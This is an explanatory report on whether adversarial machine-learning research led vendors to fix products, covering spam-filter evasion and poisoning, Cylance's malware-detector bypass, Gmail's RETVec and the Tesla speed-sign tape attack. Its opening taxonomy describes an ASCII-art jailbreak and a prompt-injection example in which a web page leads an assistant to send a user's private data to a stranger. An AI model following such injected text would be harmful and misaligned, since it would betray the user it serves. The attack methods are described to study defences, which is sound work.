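# Did Academic Research on Attacking Machine Learning Change Deployed Products?

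## What would show that a research paper changed a product?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. These systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and an attacker can exploit the statistical patterns they learn. Work on the subject goes back to spam filtering. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues showed that a spammer could alter a message so that a simple statistical filter misjudged it. The field grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make neural networks mislabel photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

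It is hard to tell whether this research changed the products people use. Outsiders usually can't see inside a spam filter or a chatbot, so they may not notice a change, and even if they do, it may have several possible causes.

### The kinds of attack

Five kinds of attack cover nearly all the cases.

- An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Eykholt and colleagues, for instance, stuck black and white stickers on road signs and a vision model misread them. (Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.)
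- Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail, and it began to block ordinary mail.
- Model extraction recovers a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20.
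- A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model do what its developer trained it to refuse. One trick is to draw the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which gets an answer from a chatbot that would refuse the plain word.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a language model reads, and the model then follows them. A web page might carry a line telling an AI assistant to send its user's private data to a stranger.

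Prompt injection works because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call it "indirect" when the instructions arrive in the data, to distinguish it from instructions that a user types directly.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, they have full access, including the model's parameters, and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, they can't see the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, though recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand tries. Attackers without access can also build an attack on one model and use it against another, which is called a transfer attack.

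In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how much access to a model's parameters helps an attacker. They attacked Magika, Google's model for identifying file types, by changing ten bytes of a file. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when they used Magika's own parameters, and 35% of the time when they developed it on a single similar model they had trained themselves. Developing it on many similar models at once made up most of the difference.

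(The "box" words are slippery. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found one paper whose "gray-box" attacker had the same knowledge as another paper's "white-box" attacker.)

### Attacking the model and attacking the product

A deployed product surrounds its model with other software, often including other models. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. The first checks whether a script or bot is behind an action. The second checks whether the account got its permissions legitimately, and the third whether it behaves as normal users do. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using classifiers for nudity and hate speech, which are common targets in research papers. An attack that needs thousands of quick queries fails at the first layer, before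 it reaches those classifiers. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them.

So an attack can be correct as research and still not affect the product. Intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for break-ins, are an extreme case. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker has no access to the deployed model's internals and no ready way to query it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), by contrast, had full access to machine-learning systems that a large company had deployed to millions of users. They report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that even an attacker who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt. Physical objects made to fool a camera worked in some frames of a video and failed in others.

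The same team also found weaknesses that no study of a single model would reveal. Many came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. Other researchers have made a product give the wrong result even though its model was right. Xiao and colleagues created images that turned into different images when the software resized them, so the model correctly labelled the resized image instead of the original.

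Gmail shows how a weakness in one model can become a weakness in a product. Thorough malware scanning is slow, so Gmail first sorts attachments by type and sends each to a specialised scanner. The Magika model did part of this sorting. By changing up to 13 bytes per file, Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases, while the files still opened normally. A malicious PDF could then go to a scanner built for another file type. But Gmail also looks at file names, and a file ending in ".pdf" appeared to go to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result, so the team had to remove the ending before their test file got through.

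Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on the subject at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found that only 20% experimented on real systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues say this is partly because researchers chose to start with models alone, in the hope that solutions would later scale up to whole systems. They add that after a decade, the results on real systems were limited. Some papers have no product to change. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences and notified the researchers behind each one, but they did not believe that any deployed system relied on those defences. It would be unfair to companies to count such papers as ones they ignored.

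### From paper to patch

When there is a product to change, the path from research to a tested change has four steps. The vendor (the company that makes the product) learns of the attack from a publication or a private notice, acknowledges the problem, and changes something. Then somebody runs the attack again to see whether the change worked.

The extraction attack on OpenAI's models went through the first three in order. Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models. The standard 90-day disclosure period applied, according to the team's web page, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Google made changes, OpenAI followed on March 3, and the paper came out after that. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and agreeing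 on a date before publishing.

A case can stop at any step, and vendors that reach the third do very different amounts of work there. Five outcomes cover the range:

1. No response: the vendor does not answer and, as far as anyone can tell, changes nothing.
2. Acknowledged only: the vendor confirms the problem and leaves the product as it was.
3. Narrow fix: a change stops the published attack but not close variants.
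4. Class-level fix: a change stops a whole kind of attack or makes it much more expensive.
5. Redesign: the vendor changes what the product does, or how it is built, because of the attack.

The grades describe what the vendor did, not whether it was right. "No response" may be sensible if the other layers around a model already stop the attack. An acknowledgement can be frank without protecting anyone. Magika's developers had written that they had not designed it to withstand attacks, but Gmail still came to depend on it for some file types.

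It is hard to tell a narrow fix from one that addresses a whole class of attacks, because the answer depends on how widely the class is defined. The 2024 extraction attack relied on log-probabilities, the scores that a language model gives to possible next words, which the companies' programming interfaces showed to customers. OpenAI and Google both modified those interfaces to make the attack harder. Yet in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could still work out which number format a model used internally from 20 such scores, returned by a single call. The earlier fix was narrow if the class is "learning anything at all about a hidden model from its scores", but the later result doesn't count against it if the class is "recovering the model's weights". The second definition is fairer because the class should follow from what the original attacker obtained,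 and a close variant is another way of obtaining the same thing.

### Evidence that the research was the cause

The strongest evidence is a statement from the vendor that it made the change because of the research, since only the vendor is in a position to know. But vendors have a reason to look responsive, and the statement often comes second-hand. For example, the claim that OpenAI and Google acted "in response to our attack" comes from Carlini and colleagues, although both companies had employees among the authors.

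A failed retest is the next best evidence. If the researchers repeat their attack and it no longer works, something in the product has changed, but perhaps only because the vendor retrained the model for unrelated reasons. Repeating the identical attack also can't show whether a fix stops only that attack or the whole class. Testing that requires new variants, made by someone who knows about the fix. Nasr and colleagues did this for their own defence before it went into Gmail. They gave a simulated attacker 512 lookalike models and full knowledge of the method except for a secret key, and that attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. They are less exact about the live product, writing in one place that the attacks are "unlikely to remain effective" and in another that none of them do.

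Timing is weaker evidence. Ordinary software gives a rough idea of how soon a fix should follow a report. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models find software flaws, reports that Google took a median of 50 days to fix Chrome flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 44 days in 2025. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaws it reports to them. A change within about four months of a private notice is therefore consistent with the notice having caused it. A later change could still be a response to the notice, because models can be slow to replace. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that had to keep an old model running beside its successor until the new one had produced enough data, so flaws in the models often stayed open for long periods. But a longer gap also leaves more time for other causes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025)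 examined the security-reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that the vendors had updated them after both academic papers and real incidents had raised the issues, so the order of events alone doesn't show which of the two prompted the updates.

A product's resemblance to what a paper recommended is the weakest evidence that the paper changed it. Engineers who have never read the paper can arrive at the same idea, especially one as general as adding a second check or limiting how often a customer may query.

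Three biases affect all of this evidence, and they don't all skew it in the same direction. One is that silent fixes make research look less effective than it was. Apruzzese and colleagues note that ordinary users of many such systems may not know whether anything happened, let alone what changed or why. In the Gmail case, the production version of Magika came to differ from the open-source one, so someone reading only the public code would not have seen the repair.

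The other two biases exaggerate the research's influence. First, researchers have much more reason to mention that a vendor fixed the problem than to report two years later that the attack still works. Second, criminals may have forced the same change. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain and picked out 100 that seemed built to evade it. The tricks were blurred logos, cropped images and misspelt company names, some of which phishers have used for decades. If the company then hardened its detector against doctored logos, the change would match the advice of many papers on image attacks, but the phishers would be the more likely cause. The same applies to face recognition. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of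 other people. A company under that kind of pressure would know that faces can be faked without reading a conference paper.

A product change is easiest to credit to research when no criminal had yet used the attack. Vassilev and colleagues list several attacks that researchers demonstrated and that led to no attacks in the wild, including evasions of Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter.

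### Who found the attack

The people who find these attacks work in universities, in the research laboratories of companies that build AI, or in security firms such as Palo Alto Networks, which reported evasions of a malware traffic detector. These groups have unequal access to vendors. The researchers who attacked Gmail worked at Google and Google DeepMind. They had the Gmail team's permission in advance, worked on the repair with the product's engineers, and saw it go live. A doctoral student who found the same 13-byte attack would have had only a reporting form. A fix that insiders obtained is therefore weak evidence that the vendor would have listened to an outsider. Judging by the interviews with 28 organisations in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), many vendors were not ready to listen to anyone.

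In practice the categories overlap. The 2024 extraction paper had fourteen authors, of whom nine listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed OpenAI, and four were at universities. The attack worked on both companies' models. Evtimov, the lead author of the study of deployed systems, belonged to the University of Washington but did the work at Microsoft. Two of the Gmail paper's authors had moved to OpenAI and Anthropic by the time it appeared.

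Companies also borrow published methods. Google's researchers found the Gmail vulnerability by adapting a method that Zou and colleagues had published for jailbreaking language models, and they describe the adaptation as largely straightforward. The workable rule is to classify each case by its finders' employers at the time, mark it as mixed if those include both the vendor and a university, and record any borrowed method separately. Under this rule, Gmail counts as a company repairing its own product, with published research recorded as a contribution.

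## Did attacks on spam, abuse and malware filters get fixed?

Spammers were trying to fool statistical filters before researchers published anything on the subject, so the influence of research on spam filtering is hard to identify. Papers published from 2004 to 2008 described better attacks than spammers were using. Developers of spam filters read some of these papers and reran at least one of the attacks, but there is little sign that they changed their software as a result. The clearest fix came in 2019, when the antivirus maker Cylance began patching its product three days after a security firm published an attack on it.

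### How innocent words hide a spam message

The most popular statistical filter of the period was naive Bayes. The user sorts some mail into spam and legitimate messages, and the filter counts how often each word occurs in each pile. For a new message it combines the evidence from all the words, on the "naive" assumption that they occur independently of one another. In the form that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), give, the odds that a message is spam are:

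P(spam) / P(legitimate) × the product, over all words in the message, of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

For each word, the filter multiplies the odds that the message is spam by a number, which is above one if the word is more common in spam and below one if it is more common in legitimate mail. It blocks the message if the final odds are above a threshold.

The programmer Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* helped popularise these filters, gave some of his own filter's word scores in *So Far, So Good* (2003). The filter assigned "refinance" a spam probability of 0.9612 and "lenders" 0.9862, or odds of about 25 to 1 and 71 to 1. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, a message with both words has odds of about 1,770 to 1 of being spam. Suppose the filter blocks any message with a spam probability above 0.9. If the spammer adds words that are five times as common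 in the recipient's legitimate mail as in spam, each added word divides the odds by five.

| Innocent words added | Odds of spam | Probability of spam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,770 to 1 | 0.999 | blocked |
| 1 | 354 to 1 | 0.997 | blocked |
| 2 | 71 to 1 | 0.986 | blocked |
| 3 | 14 to 1 | 0.934 | blocked |
| 4 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.739 | delivered |

Adding four words is enough to get the message past the filter without changing the sales pitch, but the spammer has to know which words to add. Graham argued in 2002 that the most innocent words, such as the names of friends and the jargon of one's job, differ for each recipient and that a spammer can't find them out.

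### Spammers moved first

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a free filter called POPFile, was already collecting spammers' tricks in January 2003. In his slides, *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003), he remarked that spammers seemed to have noticed POPFile and similar programs and had started to respond. By August, Graham was receiving spam padded with random dictionary words or passages from books and news stories. Other messages contained misspellings such as "V1agra".

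Most of these attempts failed. Graham's filter gave "V1agra" a spam probability of 0.9998, higher than the 0.9848 it gave the correct spelling, because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in legitimate mail. Spammers kept trying anyway. In *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004), Anthony Baxter, a developer of the free filter SpamBayes, said that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random words. Not long before, he had seen one or two such messages a week.

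Filter developers changed their software in response to what they saw in their own mail. The spam filter POPFile did poorly at first. Its developer, Graham-Cumming, then changed its parser to record spammers' tricks, such as disguised spellings of words typical of spam, and to pass each trick to the classifier as if it were a word. With these and other parsing improvements, POPFile reached an accuracy of over 99.8%.

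Real spam also influenced the design of SpamAssassin, another free filter. In the discussion of *Bug 3173*, one contributor objected to a proposed limit on how many words the filter would process per message. Spammers were already padding their mail with junk, and the padding had failed because the filter scored only the 15 most significant words. With a limit, the filter might throw some of those 15 away.

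*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) says on its first page that spammers had already learned to insert "non-spam" words and break up spammy ones, that developers had modified their filters to detect this, and that spammers had moved on to new tricks. So the basic idea of adding innocent words can't count as a research finding that vendors later fixed, though whatever the papers added to it can.

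### What the papers added

At the 2004 Spam Conference at MIT, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on the spam filter POPFile, later described in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). The first added random words to spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages were delivered. The second added feedback by putting a web bug in each message, which is a remote image that tells the sender when somebody opens the mail. Graham-Cumming used these reports to train a second Bayesian filter on which added words had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a short list of words that could get spam through. Blocking remote images defeats the second attack because it cuts off the feedback.

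(Filter authors called all of this "Bayesian poisoning", although adding words to get one message delivered is an evasion attack in the terms used here.)

On a mailing list for programmers, Skip Montanaro pointed out that a spammer could find the words more easily by gathering them from web pages and public postings where an email address appears. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in *spam classification breaker* and reported having tried this. Around 40% of the uncommon words near Graham-Cumming's own address had appeared only in legitimate mail. The method was less effective than the web bug, but it weakened Graham's argument that a spammer cannot learn a stranger's vocabulary.

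Dalvi and colleagues, all at the University of Washington, treated spam filtering as a game. Each change to a message loses the spammer something, since a message that no longer sells anything is useless. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the message under the filter's threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. The filter's designer can do the same calculation, predict the disguised message and adjust the classifier to catch it. In their experiments, this did much better than an ordinary naive Bayes filter. But they assumed that each side knew what the other stood to lose and that the spammer knew the filter's model completely. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the spammer unrealistic and thought it was still unclear whether the method would work against a real spammer.

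Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled: a naive Bayes filter and a "maximum entropy" filter, which has the same form but sets its word weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in ordinary English, such as news articles, and rare in spam worked better. With the best source of ordinary text for each filter, adding 112 such words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got half of it past the maximum entropy filter.

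An attacker who can send test messages needs far fewer words. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the accepted message a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message that only just counts as spam. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn, and any word that gets it accepted is a good one. After three to four thousand test messages, 59 words were enough against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. A longer search of more than 60,000 messages reduced these numbers to 29 and 9. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate but easier to fool, because it gave some words very large weights.

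This is a black-box attack, and spammers had the access it requires. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, explained in a blog post (Mason 2004, in *Spam*) that keeping a filter's code secret doesn't stop spammers from testing their mail against it, because they open an account with AOL, Yahoo!, Hotmail or Gmail and send messages to themselves.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. Their simpler attack with test messages had cut the spam blocked by naive Bayes by 63%, and the spam blocked by maximum entropy by more than 99%. After retraining on messages altered in this way, both filters did about as well as before the attack. However, the new test messages drew on the same list of 1,000 words as the retraining messages, so the experiment did not test how the retrained filters would do against a new list. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assume, "and hope!",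 that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

Filters of this kind already retrained whenever a user corrected a mistake, so it would have been hard to tell a vendor that followed the advice to retrain from one that had never read it. Meek worked at Microsoft, which owned Hotmail, so the research could have reached a product, but the paper reports no change to Hotmail's filter. He and his co-author had attacked filters that they trained themselves, so they had no flaw in the live service to report.

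### How filter developers responded

The developers of free filters worked on public mailing lists, so their reactions are unusually easy to follow. In 2004 Greg Wittel and Felix Wu reported that adding 50 common English words to a message would get it past SpamBayes, but that another filter, CRM114, withstood the same attack. The SpamBayes developers were discussing the result within weeks, and one of them, Tony Meyer, wrote a script to repeat the experiment.

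Whether the attack worked depended on whose mail had trained the filter. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Meyer (2004) found that SpamBayes did even worse than in the original paper when trained on similar public collections of mail. It accepted 781 of 1,000 spam messages as legitimate with 100 added words, and 986 with 200. After training on Meyer's own mail, it accepted none as legitimate, regardless of the number of added words or which of three training methods was used. Many did move from "spam" to SpamBayes's middle category, "unsure", including 495 of 1,000 with 100 added words under one of those methods.

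Meyer also objected that the test message had only a sender and a subject line, although a filter gets much of its evidence from the rest of the header. In the same thread, Pitt (2004) expected continued training to make common words neutral or even suspicious once enough spam contained them.

The objections were fair. A personal filter trained on one person's mail was harder to attack than the published result implied. But an "unsure" rating is only a partial success for the defender, since some mail programs leave such messages in the inbox. Large webmail services also had less of the protection that personal training provides if they used one filter for everyone. The case's grade is "acknowledged only". Meyer did propose one change around this time, but the idea came from a competing filter, DSPAM. Its method removes words whose scores look out of place next to their neighbours', as scores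 in a string of random words tend to do.

POPFile is a better test of whether a published attack leads to a fix, because its own author helped publish the attack. POPFile counted every repetition of a word as new evidence, and Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited this in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*. They took a real spam message that POPFile had caught, giving odds of about 5,800 to 1 that it was spam, and added the word "one" a thousand times.

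POPFile treated the word "one" as nearly neutral, giving it a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam, so a single occurrence favoured legitimate mail by a factor of only 1.15. Repeating the word a thousand times raised that factor to a number with more than 60 digits. This outweighed everything else in the email, and POPFile accepted the message with near certainty. For long-time users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English words leaned towards legitimate mail, so a spammer could pick a common word almost at random and succeed more often than not.

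Correcting POPFile's mistake made the filter worse, because marking the message as spam added a thousand spam counts to an ordinary word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three such messages, padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", and reclassified each one as spam. POPFile then blocked a short, friendly email that used those words.

Graham-Cumming, who had helped design the attack, also helped propose three defences that would have taken little work: ignoring more of the common words, limiting how often a word counts within one message, or ignoring words with a probability near 0.5. The list of changes for the next version, released in June 2007, covered a new default database, better handling of Japanese and various smaller repairs, but none of the three defences (Graham-Cumming, 2007). The December announcement of version 1.0 listed Gmail support and new colour schemes, and did not mention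 the defences either (Graham-Cumming, 2007). A small unlisted change is possible, but on the public record the flaw was only acknowledged, not fixed. Graham-Cumming blamed the long gap before the June release mostly on being busy with other things, which is probably a common reason flaws in free software go unfixed.

Graham-Cumming had also given an overall verdict in February 2006, after going through the published attacks and testing a new one. It involved flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, so as to dilute the score of every real spam word. It worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. The conclusion was that such attacks were real, "but either impractical or defeatable", and that research should continue so that defenders would find the working ones before spammers did. (Companies were less careful. Postini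 and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that these attacks worked against Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said that they had little effect.)

### Poisoning SpamBayes

The 2008 poisoning attack came from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. The attacker can't label messages, so the attack relies on the victim to do it. The attacker sends spam, the victim marks it as spam, and SpamBayes raises the spam score of every word in it. If the message contains an entire English dictionary, the score of every ordinary word rises slightly.

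The researchers tested the attack on a collection of real email, with 10,000 training messages. Their most practical version used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, because these include slang and common misspellings. When 1% of the training messages came from the attacker, the spam filter SpamBayes misjudged 36% of legitimate mail. A narrower version targeted one expected message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in that message, SpamBayes changed its verdict on 60% of the targets.

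The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack mail reached 2% of the total, it contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined. Anyone who looked at message size could easily notice that.

They also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before learning from a message, the filter trains on a small sample of mail with and without it, and discards the message if including it makes the filter much worse at recognising legitimate mail. In a small experiment, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrower attack, because a message aimed at one future email doesn't visibly worsen how the filter classifies the mail already in the sample.

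The paper reached the developers within days. Mason (2008) summarised it in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, and objected that it was very similar to a 2004 technical report that Mason had co-written. That report had shown that common words in the training spam could cut a filter's precision (the share of blocked messages that really are spam) from 84% to 67%, but Mason had not seen spammers use the attack in the four years since. Mason also suspected that the attack needed very large messages, and suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each one. Still, Mason thought that RONI "might be worthwhile". A user, Van Gasse (2008), replied that they already did something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

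Nobody in that exchange agreed to build it, so the grade is again "acknowledged only". The reasoning was defensible, because poisoning blocks the victim's legitimate mail, which doesn't help a spammer unless the victim gives up on the filter altogether. A company trying to suppress a competitor's bid is a more plausible user of the narrower attack, but it wouldn't show up in the spam that developers looked at, so Mason's argument from experience was weaker there.

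Over these years, the developers acted on the attacks that arrived in their own inboxes and mostly discussed the others. Jonathan Zdziarski, who wrote DSPAM, thought that developers were reacting to spammers. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008), he wrote that filtering had become the cat-and-mouse game that developers had expected learning filters to end.

### Gmail's answer to altered characters

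Fifteen years later, Google rebuilt part of Gmail's spam filter to cope with disguised words. A neural network can't process text directly, so a component called a vectorizer first turns each word into a list of numbers. Common vectorizers look up words or word fragments in a fixed vocabulary. A spelling such as "vi@gra" either isn't in the vocabulary or breaks into fragments unrelated to the original word.

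*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the replacement, which has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's standard code number as 24 binary digits. A small neural network compresses the result into 256 numbers. The team trained this network on words from 157 languages. They made 20 copies of each word and altered 16 of them by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping characters. Training pushed the outputs for copies of the same word together and the outputs for different words apart. A disguised word therefore tends to produce an output close to the original's, so the spam classifier can treat the two alike.

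Google announced that the change improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives (legitimate messages marked as spam) by 19.4%. In the paper, Bursztein and colleagues describe a test on Google's internal data in which the new filter caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed, while the share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51%. Those figures imply that the old filter missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%, which is still a large gain for a service of Gmail's size. The announcement very likely uses the same measure, because a filter that already catches almost 99% of spam can't catch 38% more.

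Google's stated reason for RETVec was the behaviour of real abusers, who use lookalike characters, invisible characters and stuffed-in keywords to get past its classifiers. The alterations in the training data imitate typing errors, at a rate chosen to match how often people make them. Bursztein and colleagues used academic attacks at the testing stage, running three published methods for altering characters (TextBugger, DeepWordBug and one by Pruthi and colleagues) against a small news classifier. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time when the classifier used SentencePiece, a common vectorizer that the Gmail test model had also used, and 44.8% of the time when it used RETVec.

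Google used the published attacks to measure progress, but it made the change because of spammers. Its own researchers found the weakness. The change is closer to a class-level fix than a narrow one, because it altered how the filter processes every word instead of adding particular disguises to a list. That grade is generous if a class-level fix has to make attacks much harder, since an attack still works almost half the time. The test also used news articles instead of Gmail messages. The new component reduced the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%, a commercial benefit that might have justified the switch even without attackers.

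RETVec also does little about Lowd and Meek's attack, because RETVec repairs odd spellings and the innocent words used in the attack are spelt correctly.

### Cylance and the video game

The same idea worked against antivirus software. CylancePROTECT, a product from BlackBerry-owned Cylance, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way around it. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reported that Skylight had noticed the product appeared to give special treatment to files from a certain video game. When Skylight's researchers appended strings of text from the game to known malware, the product classified most of the malware as harmless. Skylight withheld some details to prevent abuse but gave the company no chance to prepare a patch before publication.

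The attack works like adding "good words" to spam. The malware stays the same and still runs, so the attacker needs no special skill. Skylight claimed success with over 83% of 384 malicious files, including well-known families such as Zeus and Emotet. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University body that publishes warnings about software flaws, puts the reported rate at about 85%. Cylance's own tests gave 50%. CERT considered the difference unimportant, since an attacker would find a working bypass with little effort either way.

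Cylance responded on 21 July, denying that the bypass was "universal", as Skylight had called it, and saying that it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances (BlackBerry, 2019). The company had already fixed the scoring that ran on its own servers, and promised to update the software on customers' computers within days. The three-day fix was therefore partial at first, but the company later told CERT that it had fully repaired the flaw and sent the patch to customers automatically.

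Cylance's fix had three parts. The company added checks to the parser, which extracts a file's measurable properties ("features") for the model, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight relative to the rest. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The last two changes resemble what Guillion and Graham-Cumming had proposed for POPFile thirteen years earlier, which was to limit how much one repeated word could count and to ignore the words that were easiest to abuse. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence.

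CERT expected the patch to stop the particular strings that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find, but doubted that it would do more. Based on attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, CERT thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave an attacker enough room. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits an attacker in ways that the structure of an image does not. CERT advised customers to add other layers of protection as well as the patch.

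The link between attack and fix is as well documented in this case as in any other. Cylance, the vendor, named the disclosure as the reason for the change, which came only three days later. It is less clear how good the fix was. Cylance tried to block more than the published strings, and if its checks worked as described, they might have stopped a whole class of appended-text attacks. But the CERT note reports no test with new variants, so "narrow fix" is the safer grade.

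Credit for the patch goes mainly to a security firm. University research played a smaller part, after the patch was made. CERT used academic work to explain why similar flaws were likely, and it advised other makers of security products to test their models with CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, three free collections of published attacks.

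## Did attacks on car cameras and image recognition get fixed?

Carmakers and their suppliers did less about attacks on their cameras than Cylance did about attacks on its antivirus software. From 2019 on, researchers told Tesla, the camera maker Mobileye and others how attackers could make driver-assistance systems misread signs, lanes and obstacles. Several companies investigated and others replied that an attentive driver would take over, but none announced a repair for cars already on the road. Newer cameras resisted one attack, though probably not because of the researchers' report. Among image services, Apple made the largest change when it cancelled a plan to scan users' photos, mainly because of privacy protests.

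### From stop signs to a strip of tape

The best-known attack on road signs didn't involve a car's own software. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, calculated where their stickers had to go for a neural network to take a real stop sign for another sign. The network did so in 100% of the pictures they took in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. These were standard research models, so no vendor had anything to fix. (Press accounts blurred this. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) describes the study as having tricked a self-driving car.)

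The models were also simpler than what a car needs. They were classifiers, which name the sign in a picture, whereas a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a street scene. Lu and colleagues (2017) made this objection within months in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, using data that the sticker team had shared. In 2018 the sticker team published an attack that worked on detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) raises the more practical objection that the attacker has to alter every sign individually and that people can see the stickers.

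The security firm McAfee tested the idea on real cars. Its researchers say in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that they began by reproducing published academic attacks on sign classifiers. They made stickers that caused their own webcam classifier to read a stop sign as "Added Lane". Cars did not yet brake for stop signs on their own, so the team switched to speed limit signs, which some cars did use.

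McAfee's researchers tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, both of which had a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. Their stickers fooled the camera almost at once, so they removed them one by one to find out how few they needed. A single piece of black tape about two inches long, extending the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, was enough to make the car display a limit of 85. If the driver then double-tapped the cruise-control lever, the car set its target speed to 85 and accelerated. In McAfee's demonstration, the driver braked at around 50 mph.

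The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* reports that McAfee ran 125 tests of various sticker designs on the Model X over four days. It tried the tape on the "3" 43 times, and the camera read 85 in 25 of those trials (58%). That is a high rate for an attack the team developed without access to Mobileye's model.

McAfee reported its findings to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye, which Intel then owned, on 3 October, and published them in February 2020. Both companies expressed interest and thanked the researchers, but neither planned to change the existing cameras. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, and owners could not upgrade to a newer generation. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016.

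Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. According to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), the company said that the altered sign could also fool a human driver, and that it had designed the camera to assist drivers, not to support autonomous driving. It added that self-driving cars would check what the camera saw against other information, such as maps. If people also misread the sign, it is closer to a forgery than to an adversarial example. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered, but that doesn't show whether they read it as 35 or 85.

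The grade for the EyeQ3 is "acknowledged only". Mobileye said that more recent versions of the camera already handled such signs. McAfee found that the latest version, in a 2020 car, did not appear to be vulnerable to the tape, though it calls its testing "very limited". The notice that Mobileye received in October 2019 can hardly have shaped the design of a camera already on sale in a 2020 car. Mobileye's engineers may have learned from the earlier academic papers, or they may have trained a better model on more signs. Neither McAfee nor Mobileye gives evidence that would show which.

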